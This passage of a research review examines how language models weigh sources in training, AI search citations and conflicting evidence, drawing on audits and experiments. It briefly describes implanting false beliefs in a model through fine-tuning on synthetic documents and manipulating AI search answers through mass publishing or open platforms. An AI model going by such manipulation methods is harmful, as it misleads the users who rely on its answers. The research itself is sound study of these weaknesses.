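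The second explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve mainly from one of them. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it answered a question. In the standard set-up, the classifiers couldn't identify which tag the original definition had carried, so the model probably doesn't use a stored record of the source when it answers. The source may affect what the model learns without leaving a trace that the model could later report to a user.

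*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same behaviour as an inference to the hypothesis about each source's reliability that best explains the model's training data. This account describes the result of training, and gradient alignment could be the mechanism that produces it.

### Agreement and truth

In all these experiments, a "reliable" source is one that agrees with other training text. Li and colleagues directly tested whether this agreement is what makes a model favor a source. They gave each of 1,000 invented people two conflicting biographies in different styles, fine-tuned Llama 2 on both, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the first style's version of a fact.

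| First style against second | First style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The researchers then invented two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other. Other biographies, written in a neutral style, backed the first group nine times as often as the second. The model now favoured the first group on new people without such backing. It could even learn the pattern when the only clue was whether a single newspaper's issue number was above or below 1,000.

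The preference for newspaper style was just as easy to change. It vanished when newspapers and novels agreed with the other text equally often, and it reversed when novels agreed more often. These results come from fine-tuning on artificial biographies, so they don't prove that pretraining works the same way, but they do show that agreement alone can create or remove a model's trust in a source.

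Agreement is a good guide to truth only if most of the text is right, or at least if the errors are scattered. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The obvious test is whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one, but this is misleading. If an error can take four forms, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text gives 50% to the right answer and 12.5% to each wrong one. The right answer then wins every comparison without the model preferring it. Krestnikov therefore added up all the possible errors:

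correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. With random errors, the largest of the four main models scored 59.0%, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the largest model showed no preference either, scoring 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, making the errors predictable lowered the score from 55% to 43%. One type of consistent rule was an exception and produced a score of 55.6%, for which Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

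These models are tiny and mathematics is a special case. If the result holds for larger models and other subjects, training partly corrects for careless sources, whose mistakes follow no pattern, but does little about errors that a whole profession or political camp shares. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can look well supported because so many pages repeat them. Developers usually remove near-duplicate pages before training, but that doesn't catch a claim that many people have put in their own words.

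### What developers keep and leave out

Developers influence what most of the training text says by choosing which text to include. Most developers start with huge crawls of the web and filter them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main methods. The simplest rules remove junk and duplicates. Other filters use small statistical models to keep pages that resemble a favoured reference text such as Wikipedia, an approach used since at least GPT-3 in 2020. More recently, developers have used large language models to grade pages for qualities such as educational value.

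FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of English web pages, uses the last method. Llama 3 graded more than 400,000 sample pages from 0 (not educational) to 5 (highly educational), and a classifier that needs less compute learned to predict those grades (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*). The collection keeps only pages that score 3 or more (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond URLs*). Models trained on it therefore learn from pages selected using Llama 3's judgments of what is educational.

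None of these filters checks whether a page is true. Suppose 90 podcast transcripts and fan pages say large doses of a vitamin prevent colds, and 10 medical reference pages say they don't. A filter that keeps 5% of the first group and 80% of the second leaves 4 or 5 pages from the first and 8 from the second, so the minority view becomes the majority. The filter has probably helped here, but it would have had the same effect if the reference pages had been wrong.

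Developers can also give some websites or subjects extra weight by showing the model their text more often. If a group of sites supplies a share s of the text and the developer samples it w times as often as the rest, its new share is:

new share = ws / (ws + 1 − s)

A group that supplies 2% of the text and gets five times the normal weight ends up with about 9%. Gao and colleagues point out that filtering has a similar effect even when nobody intends it, because some subjects and formats pass more often than others. Web text is also concentrated in a small share of sites to begin with. In DCLM, another filtered collection, the most common 0.2% of site names account for about 42% of the text.

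A filter that selects encyclopaedic or educational prose will tend to exclude conversation, personal testimony, dialect and blunt practical advice. Although some of this text is worthless, some is the only record of what people outside universities and newsrooms know or think. The political effect is harder to predict. If one side produces more reports and the other more talk radio, a filter could shift the political balance of the text without using any political criterion. Measuring this would require classifying pages by political lean before and after filtering.

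### Training with web addresses attached

Ordinary pretraining gives a model the text of a page but not its source, unless the page mentions it. Gao and colleagues put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model had to predict only the text after the name. For the last 10% of training, they left the names out so the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) did as well on a set of ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

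Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi report a larger reduction in training from using full web addresses. Their model matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion. But the difference in accuracy was modest. After 100 billion tokens, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests and the ordinary model 46.7%. The gain also depended on putting five worked examples in the prompt. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%.

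When Gao and colleagues put the name of a trivia site in front of questions that needed common sense, their model got 60.9% right, compared with 53.6% when they used the name of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The model had clearly connected site names with different kinds of text. It could also have learned which websites to trust and concentrated on those, but the trivia site's name may have helped simply because it signals that a quiz answer comes next.

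Other results suggest that learned trust isn't the main reason labels help. Replacing each site name with a meaningless code worked equally well, so the model didn't need to know what "Wikipedia" means. It could still have learned which codes to trust, since Krasheninnikov's tags were meaningless codes too. Topic labels provide stronger evidence. Short ones, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well as site names, though they don't identify who wrote the page. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues got a similar saving from detailed quality scores, and found no lasting benefit from combining the scores with addresses. Labels may help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

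Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritise useful sources or just organises the text better without learning which groups are good. Researchers could test this by training a model on sites that contradict each other and checking which site's version it repeats. The benchmark scores measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether a model favours one site's claims over another's.

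### When a warning label fails

Warning labels on false documents mostly don't stop a model from learning the false claims during fine-tuning. Mayne and colleagues (2026), who call this problem negation neglect, fine-tuned models on documents that were marked as false. The models still expressed the false claims 88.6% of the time on average. Labelling the documents as coming from an unreliable source did not prevent this either.

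In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and famous, invented but believable, or absent. These changes made no difference to how firmly the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief on some tests, though this also made the documents vaguer. The documents were most effective when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Telling the model after training that it had just been trained on something false and should rely on common sense lowered its belief only slightly.

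The experiments differed in how well the training data supported their labels, which may explain why these findings look incompatible with the two-stage experiment. Definitions with Krasheninnikov's unreliable tag repeatedly contradicted answers elsewhere in the training text, so a model that absorbed them predicted those answers worse. When a sentence says that a document is false or comes from a bad source, but nothing else in the fine-tuning data contradicts the document, absorbing its claims doesn't worsen the model's predictions in this way. The model can learn to predict both the warning and the claim. On this account, a warning works in training only if other text supports it.

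The two-stage experiment also measured a difference between sources, so the model may still have absorbed a good deal from both. Even in the first stage, it took in some of the definitions that contradicted the answers. One control run by Krasheninnikov and colleagues resembles negation neglect on a small scale. They skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags instead of random strings. The model did better with "is" than with "is not" when asked for the person's name, but no better when asked about the person's country or other attributes.

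Another possible explanation is volume. If tens of thousands of documents repeat a claim, the source's reputation may have little effect on whether the model believes it. A test that varied both the number of documents and the amount of contradicting text would show which explanation is right. Until then, a developer who doesn't want a model to believe a body of propaganda shouldn't rely on labelling it as propaganda. Leaving it out, or adding text that shows where it is wrong, looks safer.

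### Rewarding the better answer

Post-training can raise or lower the weight a model has learned to give a source. The scores that guide it usually come from a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer when they follow written guidelines. If raters are told to judge accuracy but have only a few minutes per answer, they may well go by whether the answer cites a familiar institution. The reward model would then learn to favor answers that do.

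Song and colleagues tested a purer version of this problem, in which the ratings were entirely fair. They used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, without a reward model. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs in which the preferred answer always chose the product that better met the shopper's request. The products carried the names of invented shops. A particular shop's name was on the better product 80% of the time in one version of the training, 50% in another and 20% in a third.

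After training, the models chose between products that met the request equally well. Models trained on the 50% version picked the shop about half the time, compared with 70% to 75% for the 80% version and only 25% to 29% for the 20% version. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for quality, even though they were never rewarded for favoring a shop.

A shortcut like this is reasonable when the model can't judge the products itself. In the 80% version, seeing the shop's name on one of two products multiplied the odds that it was the better one by four (0.8/0.2). The shortcut becomes a problem when the model could have judged the products, or when the pattern no longer holds.

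The same method can undo a preference. Before this training, all three models favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress, choosing it 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. Training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time reduced this to between 50% and 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it between 18% and 25% of the time.

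But if one source really is better 80% of the time, training on balanced pairs keeps the model from learning that. Balancing is still worthwhile for shopping, where the model can check the product description against the request. It is less suitable for medicine, where the model often can't check a trial and the health agency's record may be the best evidence it has. Balancing also requires somebody to judge which answer is better without looking at the source. This is easy for a product with listed features, but raters may disagree about which answer to a disputed political question is better.

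How much of this happens in commercial models is unknown because developers rarely publish the full mix of pretraining text, the filter settings, the detailed instructions to raters or the preference pairs. Song and colleagues found that the models they tested, some of them commercial, tend to give higher preference scores to websites whose items meet users' requirements well. A learned shortcut would produce this result, but the models could equally have picked up the sites' reputations from pretraining. Outsiders with access only to the finished product can't tell which explanation is right, but developers could by measuring the same source preferences after pretraining and again after each stage of post-training.

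## Which sources AI search finds and cites

Search engines, publishers and users all help decide which pages a model gets to judge, whatever preferences it learned in training.

### From question to citation

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps in an AI search. The model interprets the question and often splits it into several shorter queries. A search tool finds pages for each query and ranks them. The model then reads the highest-ranked text, writes a summary and attaches links.

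A source can drop out at any of these steps. If someone asks whether large doses of a vitamin prevent colds, the model might search for "vitamin cold prevention trials", which favours medical sites, or for "vitamin megadose benefits", which favours sites that sell or recommend the pills. The user often doesn't see the query.

The search tool then narrows the web to a short list of pages. In the live-search study by Song and colleagues, the models chose from about nine results per search and couldn't open the pages, so having the right fact in its tenth paragraph gave a page no advantage. Many commercial assistants open only some of the pages they find.

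The model leaves out more pages when it chooses its links. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website at all. A model can also answer from what it learned in training, even about news. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off, and all four showed extensive knowledge of current events. Users can therefore get a newspaper's reporting without a link to the newspaper.

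A link also doesn't guarantee that the answer matches the page. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that the assistants routinely misrepresented news content.

### Blocked crawlers and licensing deals

Search engines and AI companies collect pages with programs called crawlers. A website can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 9.5% of the websites examined disallowed the crawler behind Common Crawl, a public collection that many developers use for training. About 6% disallowed the crawlers that fetch pages for AI answers, and 4% disallowed Google's search crawler. More than 14% of news and politics sites disallowed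 OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Some news outlets disallowed all the popular AI crawlers except that of a company that had paid for a licence.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites two studies in which reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers several times as often as sites known for misinformation did. A model could therefore end up with a worse selection of pages than an ordinary reader, even if it favors reputable outlets whenever they appear in its search results.

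The BBC is the clearest case of a missing source. IPPR, a progressive British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 for *Revealed* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet. Perplexity used it for 36% of the queries. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, appeared for 61 queries and used the BBC for 52.5% of them. The BBC's absence from ChatGPT isn't evidence of how much the model trusts it, because BBC News doesn't allow ChatGPT to use its content. An OpenAI spokesperson said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that the company respects the choice of publishers that do this.

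Perplexity cited the BBC although the BBC blocks its crawler too. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that the internet company Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks with undeclared crawlers. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and had changed its agreements with outside crawling companies so that they would respect it too.

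Licensing deals may make an outlet more likely to be cited. In IPPR's count, the *Guardian*, which has a deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the *Telegraph* appeared in 4%, GB News in 3% and the *Daily Mail* in none. The gap could reflect the deal, or it could reflect political bias, since the *Guardian* leans left and the other three lean right. But the *Guardian* also appeared in 53% of Gemini's answers, which a deal with OpenAI can't explain. Its website is largely free to read, and that may matter more. IPPR's count can't separate these causes, and its sample of 100 queries is small.

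Until this year, a site could stay out of Google's AI Overviews only by giving up ordinary search traffic. After an order from the British competition regulator, Google added a setting that removes a site from the overviews without affecting its search ranking, and opened it to all websites on 31 August 2026. Liu looked at 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and so seemed likely to opt out. A week later, the overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of them, and by mid-November there was no sign that large numbers had left since.

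Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu had to infer which sites had left by looking for those that kept their search ranking but lost their citations. One firm that publicly announced it was leaving fits this pattern. Before it left, the overviews cited it on 6 of the 10 pages where it ranked highly, and afterwards on none of 7. Liu suggests that most sites stay because a citation brings some visitors and leaving would give their place to a competitor. Access therefore explains little about which sites are missing from Google's overviews, though it can explain a great deal about which are missing from ChatGPT's answers.

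### What the citation audits found

The largest audit of news citations covers real conversations from March to May 2025. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Users had entered their own questions on a site that shows two models' answers side by side. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and those were distributed as follows:

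| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share going to the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| High-quality outlets, among those with a rating | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Reuters alone received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The Gini index measures how unequally the citations are spread:

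G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

Here U is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of citations outlet i received, and x̄ is the average. The index is 0 if every outlet has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one outlet has nearly all of them. It is sensitive to rarely cited outlets. Four outlets with ten citations each give an index of 0. If the model also cites four others once each, the index rises to 0.41, although the original four's share of citations falls from 100% to 91%. This is why Perplexity has a higher index than Google even though its top 20 outlets have a smaller share of its citations. Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881.

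Yang measures political lean using American Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to voter registrations. An outlet counts as left-leaning if mostly Democrats share its links. On this measure the *New York Times*, CNN and the *Guardian* are in the centre, while the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian news site RBC lean left. Counting the *New York Times* as left-leaning would make the skew larger than Yang found, and leaving out foreign sites would probably make it smaller. Right-leaning outlets would be almost absent either way.

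Users' votes are unlikely to correct this. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political lean nor the quality of the outlets was significantly related to which answer the user preferred, but users tended to prefer longer answers.

Some of the pattern may come from ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues ran 55,936 queries, based mostly on topics trending in July and August 2025, through six AI search engines and through Google and Bing. The AI engines linked to an average of 4.3 pages per response, and the traditional engines to 10.3. Of all the websites that appeared, 38% came up in both kinds of search and 37% only in the AI engines. The 37% figure probably overstates the difference, because the researchers looked only at the first page of Google and Bing results, so a site on the second page would count as missing.

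When an AI engine cited a site that Google or Bing also returned, it was most often the one they had ranked first. The AI engines also favoured pages that were easier to read. All eight engines, including Google and Bing, averaged somewhat left of centre on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets. Overall, the AI engines' sources were no more credible or politically neutral than those of the traditional engines. Wikipedia made up almost a third of the rated citations, so these averages depend heavily on its rating.

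In another audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked whether the cited pages were AI-generated. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited pages, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

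The true share could be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. It made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before 2022. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong, and some of these pages were on government websites. But several AI-written pages may draw on the same few originals, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

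The audits also differ on how much assistants rely on journalism. News outlets received 9% of the citations in Yang's data and 40% in IPPR's. They barely appeared among the 25 most-cited sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, where government sites and Wikipedia dominated. IPPR asked only news questions, which probably explains most of the difference.

### The missing Icelandic broadcaster

An Icelandic study shows that a small change in how researchers run a test can also change the result. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI version of Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but independent service at the University of Iceland that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The test took place before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming membership talks. Google's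 Gemini answered 287 questions twice, once from the service's own archive and once by searching the web.

None of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs checked 187 of the answers and flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 65 (35%). They complained most often about partisan outlets and opinion pieces, which the prompt had told the model to avoid. Answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from the prose. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewers may have had pro-EU views, and usually only one reviewer checked each answer.

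The system's news citations leaned right, unlike those in Yang's audit. The researchers used a national survey to measure each outlet's skew, the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left. The cited outlets averaged +0.17, compared with a national figure near zero. This finding is based on 153 citations to nine outlets.

The researchers then ran the questions again with the same model, the same search tool and a nearly identical prompt. The model cited RÚV 50 times, and the rightward skew vanished (−0.01). The only other differences were that the model gave its citations in a structured list instead of in the text of its answer, and that the runs took place a few days apart. The study can't show which difference mattered, but neither the omission of RÚV nor the rightward skew was a stable trait of the model.

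The second run also tested whether listing trusted websites in the prompt helps. With the list, 21% of citations went to sites on it. Without the list, 12% did, and the model still cited RÚV 50 times. Restricting the model to the archive solved the trust problem, but fewer answers addressed the question. Reviewers judged that 48.5% of the archive answers did, compared with 91.5% of the web answers. The archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they didn't cover a question, the model usually reported this.

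### Why a skewed count doesn't prove a skewed model

Each stage of search can multiply an imbalance from the stage before. For two groups of outlets, the ratio of their citations is a product of four ratios:

citation ratio = supply × access × search ranking × model's selection

Suppose left-leaning outlets publish 60 articles on a subject and right-leaning outlets publish 40. Crawlers can read 48 of the left-leaning articles and 24 of the right-leaning ones, because more of the right-leaning outlets have paywalls or block crawlers. The search returns 12 and 4 of these. A model that cites half of the articles it receives from each side will cite 6 left-leaning articles and 2 right-leaning ones. The left-to-right ratio is 1.5 for articles published, 1.33 for the share crawlers can read, 1.5 for the share of those that the search returns, and 1 for the share of those that the model cites. These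 multiply to 3, so three quarters of the citations go to left-leaning outlets even though the model cites both sides at the same rate.

Yang notes that the audit can't identify the cause of its pattern, but some evidence suggests that the earlier stages contribute. Yang describes a study in which Jaidka and Furniturewala ran more than 80,000 queries through Google News and an AI search tool built on GPT-4o. The AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning overall than Google News's.

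The user's wording also affects which sources a search finds. Earlier audits of Google, cited by Yang, found that queries with different political leanings brought up results with different leanings. Different outlets use the terms "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", so a search engine that matches words will probably return different articles for each.

People can also publish material in order to get it cited. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that citations on ten AI search platforms concentrated on a limited set of websites, many of which let anyone with an ordinary account publish, and that material posted there could reach the answers. Publishing in large volume can have a similar effect. Einarsson and colleagues describe a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which a third of the tested responses from leading chatbots repeated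 claims from a Kremlin-linked network that publishes millions of articles a year. Later research attributed such citations mainly to a shortage of authoritative pages on obscure questions. If that is right, publishing a reliable article on a neglected subject may help more than giving the model another instruction.

None of this shows that the model is neutral. It writes the search queries, and its selection ratio may be far from 1.

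### What models select from the results

Song and colleagues measured selection on its own, using 1,500 requests about shopping, 786 about hotels and 2,536 about research papers. They used Bradley–Terry scores to rate how strongly each of 12 models favoured each website among results that met the same requirements.

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most common sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 scores differed significantly from the average site's. The typical preferred site led by 15 percentage points, and the typical avoided site trailed by 18. The models largely agreed. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided its rival Expedia. In searches for research papers, every model favoured the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, and avoided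 the blogging platform Medium. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

The researchers then tested whether these preferences could outweigh the user's request. They paired results that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better result met. Among comparisons where the model selected just one of the two, the median rates were:

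| Worse result comes from | Better result comes from | Model selects the worse result |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred site | an avoided site | 68% |
| a neutral site | a neutral site | 19% |
| an avoided site | a preferred site | 2% |

The sites' names probably don't explain the whole gap between 68% and 2%. Many of the avoided sites in shopping and travel were social media, such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. A booking page lets the user reserve a room, but a Facebook post usually doesn't, and the requirement check could miss that difference. Comparisons with neutral sites fit this explanation. In most models, a better result from an avoided site lost to a neutral site's result more often than a worse result from a preferred site beat one.

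The hiding and swapping tests isolate the effect of a site's name. In the hiding test, the researchers removed the web addresses from the same lists of results and replaced site names in the text with "the website". Restoring this information raised the preferred sites' scores by an average of 5.8 points and lowered the avoided sites' scores by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models tested, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the change. Hiding the names weakened the preferences but didn't remove them, so the models were also responding to differences in the text.

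In the swapping test, the models chose between two matched results, first with their real sites attached and then with the sites exchanged. All 12 models chose a result more often when it carried the preferred site's name, whether the results were products, research papers or hotels, though three of the hotel differences were not statistically significant. The difference was largest for products, at 19 to 65 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest difference, choosing whichever product carried the preferred site's name about 82% of the time. The difference was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels.

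Missing prices may be one cause of this preference. When a shopper set a price limit and the extract didn't mention a price, some models justified choosing a preferred shop in their written reasoning by saying that it usually has low prices. That is reasonable when the price is missing, but the shop's name should matter less once the price is known. Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products and retested five models. The preferred shop's share fell in all of them, from 88% to 59% in Tulu 3 8B but only from 96% to 94% in Qwen3.5-27B. Missing prices therefore explain much of the preference in some models but very little in others.

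Telling the models that a shop's web address had no relation to the product's price changed almost nothing, but telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced the preferred shop's share by 7 to 23 percentage points. The second instruction replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and it works only if the developer already knows which shop the model avoids.

The study didn't cover health searches, but short extracts leave out information there too. If an extract from the health agency's page omits how many people took part in the vitamin trials, a model may rely on the agency's name instead. The model could often find the number by opening the page.

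## How a model chooses between sources that contradict each other

When a search returns both the health agency's page and the podcast transcript, the model has to decide how to handle the contradiction. In an early study of this step, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web paragraphs that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, without source names, web addresses or dates, and asked for a yes or no. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

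In four of the five models, the paragraphs closest in meaning to the question tended to win. When the researchers added scientific references or more information to the paragraphs, or made their tone more neutral, win rates stayed the same or fell, even though such changes tend to make people trust a text more. Adding an opening line to introduce the text as being about the question raised win rates substantially.

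Ignoring the references wasn't obviously a mistake, since anyone can add references to a web page, and another language model had added these. Giving weight to the opening line is harder to justify, because it contains no evidence.

The experiment tested models from 2023 and left out source names, so it couldn't show whether a famous name would have outweighed relevance. Later studies include the names, and also vary how often a claim appears and what the user believes.

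### Institutions above individuals

Schuster and colleagues invented government agencies, newspapers, named people and social media users for their label-swap test on 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. All 13 models they tested have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

Each model ranked sources consistently. If a model favoured government agencies over newspapers and newspapers over people, it also favoured agencies over people. Eleven models ranked both institutions, government agencies and newspapers, above both people and social media users. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, with people and social media users last. Rewording the instructions did not change this order, although only nine models then ranked both institutions on top.

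The models preferred newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Schuster's prompts included these figures. Ashkinaze and colleagues had found almost no link between a real site's popularity and how far models revised their answers, but their prompts gave only the site's name. A model may use a figure in a source's label that it wouldn't otherwise recall.

Personal traits mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles. They also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject of the table. The preference for women is the opposite of what some studies of human readers have found.

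Every model favoured a table with any named source, even a random username, over one marked "No source available". Part of this preference was probably a reaction against the label itself. When the researchers removed that label, the preference for institutions shrank, and naming an individual helped in some models but not others.

Without source labels, eight of the 13 models gave an average probability below 10% to the option of saying the question couldn't be answered. Larger models gave it a higher probability in three of the four model families. Llama 3.2 3B gave it 3% and Llama 3.1 70B gave it 44%, while all three OLMo 2 models gave it 1% or less.

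The right order of sources depends on the subject, so the researchers don't recommend the ranking as a rule. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would get that case wrong.

### When repetition beats authority

Schuster and colleagues next tested the models with two social media accounts that made the same claim, contradicting a government agency. They presented the accounts' claim in three ways and measured how far each presentation moved the models away from the preference they had shown when only one account contradicted the agency.

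| How the social media claim appears | Accounts | Copies of the table | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One account, with its table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

All 13 models sided with two social media accounts over the government when the accounts had separate tables. The models stayed with the government when both accounts were named above a single table. They sided with social media again when one account's table appeared twice.

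The top and bottom rows show nearly the same shift, even though the bottom row adds text without adding a source. If the models were counting sources, the bottom row would show no shift, and the middle row, which adds a source without adding text, would match the top row. Most of the apparent preference for the majority was a response to repeated wording.

If the sources are independent, we can calculate how large the shift should be. Suppose the agency is right 80% of the time (odds of 4) and each account 60% of the time (odds of 1.5). Against one account, the odds in the agency's favour are 4/1.5, a probability of 73%. Against two independent accounts, they are 4/1.5², or 64%. The model should still favour the agency unless each account is right more than two thirds of the time. Showing the model one account's table twice should leave the probability at 73%. Even two separate accounts may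 not be independent here, because identical tables of a dozen entries suggest that one account copied the other.

Source labels still mattered. Models usually favored a repeated table with no source over a single table with a named source, but repetition had its strongest effect when neither table had a source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) found that splitting and merging records without changing their content also changed how much weight models gave the evidence. The size of this effect varied between models.

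Metales and colleagues obtained a different result when they asked models to judge whether a single claim was true, with no rival claim in the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B, which Schuster's team also tested, accepted 71% of false claims after three identical reports from three outlets, but none when all three reports came from one outlet. Microsoft's phi4, another small model, accepted 90% when the three reports came from different outlets and 62% when they came from one, compared with 21% after a single report. Identical reports from several sources were persuasive in both tasks, but repetition by one source may matter more when a model must pick between two values than when it can reject a claim.

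Recognising that reports share an origin doesn't solve the problem either. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several articles about the same clinical trial. It also cites a study by Naphade in which paraphrases of one document persuaded models more than distinct supporting documents did. In the vitamin case, six websites that each paraphrase the podcast's claim could be more persuasive than six that copy it verbatim.

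### Warnings, retraining and removing copies

The easiest way to counter the effect of repetition is to give the model an instruction. Schuster and colleagues told the models to identify which sources supported each option, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect in all four model families, but only Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama model tested, returned to its original ranking.

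Their second remedy retrains the model by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. Here, a copy of Gemma 3 4B learned to imitate the original. The copy saw each pair of contradictory tables twice, once as normal and once with one table repeated. In both cases, its target was the answer that the original gave *without* the repetition:

loss = 0.2 × gap on the normal prompt + 0.8 × gap on the repeated prompt

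Each gap measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the target (Kullback–Leibler divergence). The larger weight trains the copy to ignore repetition, and the smaller one keeps its other preferences from changing.

Training used only newspapers and named people as sources, and the test used agencies and social media accounts. Training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when an agency contradicted an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When an agency contradicted a social media account, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

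This shows that a small model can learn to disregard repeated tables, at least when the copies are exact. The team tested only one model and doesn't know whether the result carries over to ordinary web pages. The method also preserves the original model's ranking of sources, even if it was a bad one. A model that learns to discount repetition might also discount real confirmation.

The experiment by Shao and colleagues shows most clearly the danger of discounting real confirmation. They told models to count each source once, using only its earliest report, but sometimes one source's reports had independent errors, as three separate surveys by the same agency might. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed these reports almost perfectly. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 points. The instruction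 helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies and harmed it when they were independent.

Metales and colleagues filter out copied articles without changing the model. In a simulated news stream, software grouped near-identical articles and showed the model only the earliest in each group. Across four models, this reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most about 4.

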